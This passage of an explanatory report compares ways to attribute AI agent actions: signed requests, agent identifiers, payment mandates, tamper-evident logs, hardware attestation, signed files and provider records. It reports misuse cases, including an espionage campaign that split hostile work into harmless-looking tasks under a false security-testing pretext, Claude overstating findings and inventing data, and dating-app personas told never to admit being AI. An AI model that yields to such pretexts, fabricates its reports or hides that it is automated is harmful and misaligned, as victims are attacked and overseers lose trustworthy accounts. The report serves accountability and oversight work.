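A request can name any address, so the name proves nothing until the check succeeds. The hypothetical intruder that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent" would fail the check unless it had a private key matching a public key that Anthropic publishes.

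The signature may cover only the destination and the address of the keys. Anyone who saw such a request could attach its signature to a different request to the same bank until the signature expired, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The signature covers the content of the request only if the agent adds a fingerprint of it. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. But the content of a payment request includes the account number and the amount, so a careful bank would require the fingerprint.

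The bank could then prove that a holder of the agent's key had asked for exactly this payment to this account. It still couldn't tell whether anyone had wanted the payment. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows neither who operates the agent nor whether the request was authorised, and they leave delegation out of their design.

Whom a signature identifies depends on who holds the key. If the reseller put one private key in every customer's copy of the agent, any customer could sign as any other, and the signature would lead only to the reseller. If each customer had a separate key, the signature would lead to the furniture firm. Meunier and Major recommend a unique pair of keys for each automated client. They also forbid designs in which sender and receiver share one secret key, because either could have made the signature and neither could prove that the other had, a weakness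 most text watermarks share.

The design is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, has listed Meunier and Major's draft among its documents since 1 September 2026. The current version expires in March 2027.

### Giving each agent a name

A web address may identify a company that runs thousands of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed a narrower agent identifier, which the company deploying an agent attaches to selected outputs, such as purchases. The identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or it might point to a particular agent and through it to the user, the deployer and the developers.

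In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving identifiers to instances of a system, such as one chat session, instead of to the model. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. They think identifiers are most warranted where a system makes financial transactions or contacts people, and the purchasing agent does both.

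Suppose the reseller gives every customer's agent a number of up to six digits, which fits easily in a payment's reference field. The bank could report the number to the reseller, who would look up the furniture firm without searching through sessions. A watermark in a single payment call couldn't carry that number. Anyone can copy the number, though, so the agent would also have to sign it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers would make it possible to act against a single agent, much as an operating system can stop one program and leave the others running. The bank could block the furniture firm's agent without cutting off the reseller's other customers. The paper also warns that thieves can steal identifiers and that attackers can use them to single out particular agents and their users. A fraudster who learned which firm's agent had written to a supplier could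 pose as the supplier and send that firm false bank details.

Services that deal only with agents can adopt agent identifiers most easily. A bank also receives requests from ordinary accounting programs, which have no identifiers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* doubts that anyone could extend such a scheme to all software. An agent that omits its identifier can therefore pass for an ordinary program.

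Checking an agent's identity also differs from checking a person's, because an agent has no single body to recognise, and its operator can start a hundred copies and delete them an hour later. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that standards bodies have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads (running pieces of software) rather than as users. Each workload gets a credential with a name inside its company's domain, and cryptography then has to tie the agent to the person or organisation it acts for.

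That tie creates a privacy problem. Meunier and Major expect signing identities to be public, and warn that a key belonging to one person would let websites track that person. They prefer keys that stand for a company or a role, but an investigator may need to identify the person. One answer is to keep the link private, so that the bank would see only a number, and the reseller or a registry would reveal who was behind it only after an incident. Everyone would then have to trust the reseller or registry that held the records.

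### Proving what the manager allowed

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how an outsider, such as a bank, could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. A firm's sign-in service already gives its software identifiers, but they are meaningful only within the firm. The bank would need a global identifier that it could check with the firm's service, which could then confirm that the agent exists.

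Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to shopping. It uses signed records, called mandates, of what the user has allowed, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. One mandate covers what to buy and another covers how to pay. Each starts as "open", with limits such as a budget, and becomes "closed" when it applies to one specific purchase and amount. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns the user's permission into evidence that a shop, card network or bank can check for itself. Each party can see only the part it needs.

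Suppose the furniture firm and its bank used the same method for invoices. The purchasing manager signs an open mandate that lists each supplier with its account number, a spending limit and an end date. The bank checks every payment against the list. The table compares this method with a signed request alone for each possible explanation of the missing money.

| What went wrong | Signed request | Signed mandate |
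|---|---|---|
| The model miscopied a digit | Valid, with the wrong account number | The account doesn't match, so the bank can refuse |
| The script used the wrong row of a table | Valid, with the wrong account number | The account doesn't match, so the bank can refuse |
| A fraudster sent new bank details | Valid, with the fraudster's account number | The bank can refuse unless the manager has signed a new mandate |
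| The manager typed the payment by hand | No agent signature | No mandate from the agent |

A mandate is the most useful of these mechanisms here because it can stop the payment rather than just help explain it afterwards. In the third row, a new mandate would also show who had accepted the fraudster's details.

A signed permission is only as good as the limits in it. Someone, quite possibly the agent, has to turn the manager's one-line request into account numbers and limits. If the manager signs the result without reading it, the signature is genuine, but the manager never considered what it permits.

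Payment companies are moving quickly on this, mostly for consumer shopping. Google and Mastercard have handed their two systems to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group will review and develop them. The Straits Times (2026), in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, reported on 10 September that the three companies had begun work on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. It would let card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents while keeping their own approval rules. A week later, Visa and Mastercard also released products for managing the risks of agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

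EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, has also proposed a way for the parties to a card payment to register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during or after the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants and banks don't routinely exchange that information today. EMVCo may also develop a way of marking payments that involve an agent. In November, PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported a new version of Visa's wallet for agents, Visa CLI.

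The EU may provide a more general route. In a footnote to its Guidelines, the European Commission suggests that agents could identify themselves with electronic attestations, which are signed statements stored in a digital wallet. It mentions the EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets. An attestation could cover an agent's identity, attributes and permissions, so a supplier's software could check a claim that the agent acted for the furniture firm. The footnote leaves open who would issue an attestation and who would withdraw it when the firm stopped using the agent.

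None of this establishes who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews the protocols agents use to communicate and prove their identity, including the Linux Foundation's A2A 1.0 (released March 2026), which lets agents pass tasks to one another. It concludes that existing protocols and products leave a "legal attribution gap". A bank can know which agent it is dealing with and still not know which company is liable for it.

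### Logs that reveal changes

A tamper-evident log would show if the furniture firm had deleted the manager's approval of the new bank details, because each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone deletes entry 40, entry 41 still contains the fingerprint of the missing entry.

The firm holds the whole log, however, so it could delete the entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. To make such tampering detectable, it has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as the bank. Changing an earlier entry would then produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the bank's copy. Deleting the entry would hardly affect a behavioural watermark.

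Software can also arrange the fingerprints as a tree. The firm could then prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by showing only that entry and 20 fingerprints totaling about 640 bytes. The bank could check the payment entry without seeing the firm's other entries.

Tamper evidence protects only what the software recorded. An operator who turns logging off, edits the script and turns logging back on leaves a log with no broken links. Outside records can expose some of these gaps. For example, a signed payment in the bank's records with no entry in the firm's log is suspicious. But nobody outside the firm sees the agent read a file or change a script, which are the steps that would explain the wrong account number.

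### Proving which model ran

A company can also prove what software produced an output with hardware attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. As the program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, including the model's weights, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A customer can then compare this fingerprint with the one the model company has published. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights. If the protected program also signs each response, the customer has evidence that this model wrote this text.

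The signed statement shows exactly what a watermark estimates, and it works for a payment call as well as for an essay. It also works for open-weight models, if the person running one wants to prove which model it is. But the model company has to run its service this way, and somebody has to keep the signed statement with the text. The proof also covers only what happens inside the protected area. If the furniture firm's script changed the account number after the model had written its call, the attestation for the model would still be valid. Attesting the firm's own server would help, since it could show that nobody had swapped the agent's software. Someone with physical access and enough skill may still be able to extract a chip's key.

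*Binding Agent ID* (2025) attempts something similar with cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. It argues that a signing key guarantees neither who the operator is nor what code the agent runs. In the proposed system, the operator passes a biometric check, a blockchain stores the identities, and the agent's software generates a proof of which program ran. The researchers built a working prototype. Generating such proofs for large computations still takes a great deal of computing power, so they suit the software around a model better than the model itself.

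Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A customer who demanded an attestation would have caught the substitution with the first response. The absence of Claude's watermark from many long texts could also have raised suspicion, but more slowly.

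### Signed files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains the main standard for signed file metadata. Software that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest, which names the tool and lists the changes it made. The manifest also includes a signature and a fingerprint of the content. The next program to edit the file can add its own manifest, so the file builds up a history. A reader's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the file.

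In the furniture case, this would be most useful for the supplier's invoice. If the supplier's accounting software had signed the PDF, the agent could have checked that nobody had changed the bank details since. A fraudster's PDF would have no signature, or somebody else's. But a missing signature would be a warning only if the agent knew that this supplier always signs its invoices, because most businesses don't.

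Signed manifests help less with the agent's own actions. A plain-text email has nowhere to put a manifest, and a payment request isn't a file. The signature also guarantees only that the signer made the statements in the manifest, so a program can sign one that names the wrong author or omits the program's use of AI. A missing manifest is as ambiguous as a missing watermark.

### What a provider's records can show

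Model companies' account records already contain a large amount of evidence about agents. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a process of detecting suspicious activity, working out who was responsible "where the evidence allows", and then banning accounts and sharing what the company has learned.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful, with Claude Code doing 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In the ten days after detecting it, Anthropic traced the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

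No single output would have revealed this, because the attackers had split the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and claimed to be testing defences for a security firm. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak it involved thousands of requests, several per second, which is far too fast for a person typing instructions.

The investigation also found that people had approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A watermark could not show which steps a person had approved.

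Claude's text carried no watermark in 2025, and a watermark would have added very little. Anthropic already had the text its model had produced. The victims mostly faced standard, freely available hacking tools, whose traffic contains no model-written words. The custom attack code would have had little room for a watermark. The long prose, which is easiest to mark, was Claude's notes on the operation, and those stayed with the attackers. If the police had later seized the notes, a watermark could have linked them to Claude but not to an account. A victim that found enough marked text on its machines might also have learned which company to call. That kind of lead could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026.

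Account records also have gaps. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, while the attackers' own software kept track of the campaign and combined the results. An accurate record can also contain false claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A tamper-evident log would have preserved those claims unchanged. Likewise, if the purchasing agent reported that it had paid the timber supplier, a signed log would prove only that it had made the report. The bank's signed receipt would be better evidence of the payment.

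This kind of tracing is routine. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to analyse. But outsiders have to rely on the company to search its records and report what it finds, as they do with a watermark whose key it keeps secret.

### Stolen keys and silent agents

Account records and signatures both identify a credential, but the person using it may have stolen it. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals can sell stolen access keys or use them to get free computing and make their activity appear to come from the keys' real owners. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the activity blended with the owners' traffic. Another account turned out to be a relay that a reseller ran for more than a dozen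 unrelated customers.

The furniture firm would face the same problem if somebody stole its agent's signing key. Every false payment request would carry a valid signature pointing to the firm. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but each bank may still accept it until it next refreshes its copy. If banks kept copies for a day, they could accept the thief's requests for up to a day after the firm removed the key. Mandates limit the damage if the manager's key is stored separately, for example on a phone, because the thief would then need both keys to pay a new account.

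Agents are harder to trace when their operators want to stay hidden. Meunier and Major designed their method for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. An operator can drop one address and set up another, or not sign at all. They also warn that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender, since most web requests are unsigned. A bank or a company under attack can still refuse unsigned requests, but the espionage group was breaking in, and the lack of a signature is unlikely to have stopped it.

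For text, a watermark can still do something that signatures can't. Anthropic describes a company whose dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, and the operators instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated. People on dating apps don't expect signed messages, so the users had no reason to suspect an unsigned one.

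Those figures give an average of at most about 94 messages per user. If each message had 20 tokens and most token choices were split 90-to-10, a watermark like Aaronson's would have put one user's collected messages about eleven standard deviations above chance. No single message would have been long enough for detection, and the EU's code of practice wouldn't have required a mark in any of them. The watermark would have identified only Claude as the source, so Anthropic would still have had to find the accounts. But it would have shown a suspicious user that the messages came from an AI, which the operators were determined to hide.

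The table compares each mechanism against the investigator's five questions, assuming the mechanism works as intended and nobody has stolen a key.

| Mechanism | Was an AI involved? | Which provider's model? | Which deployment or session? | On whose authority? | Is the record complete and unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-bit text watermark | Probably, in long and lightly edited text | Probably | No | No | No |
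| Behavioural watermark with an identifier | Probably, in a long log | No | Yes, if each deployment has its own identifier | No | No |
| Signed request | No, since any program can sign | No | Yes, if each deployment has its own key | No | Only the signed parts are unaltered |
| Signed agent identifier | Yes, if the deployer attaches one | If the linked information names it | Yes | Only if it links to the principal | No |
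| Delegation credential or mandate | Yes, if it names the agent | No | Yes, if it names the instance | Yes, within the limits in it | Only the permission is unaltered |
| Tamper-evident log | If the entries include it | If the entries include it | If the entries include it | If someone logged the approval | Unaltered since the last outside copy, but perhaps incomplete |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers the session | No | Only for the protected program and what it signs |
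| Signed file metadata (C2PA) | If the signer states it | If the signer states it | Rarely | No | The file is unaltered since signing |
| Provider's account records | Yes | Yes | Yes, down to the account | Sometimes, from the prompts | Only for the use of that provider's model |
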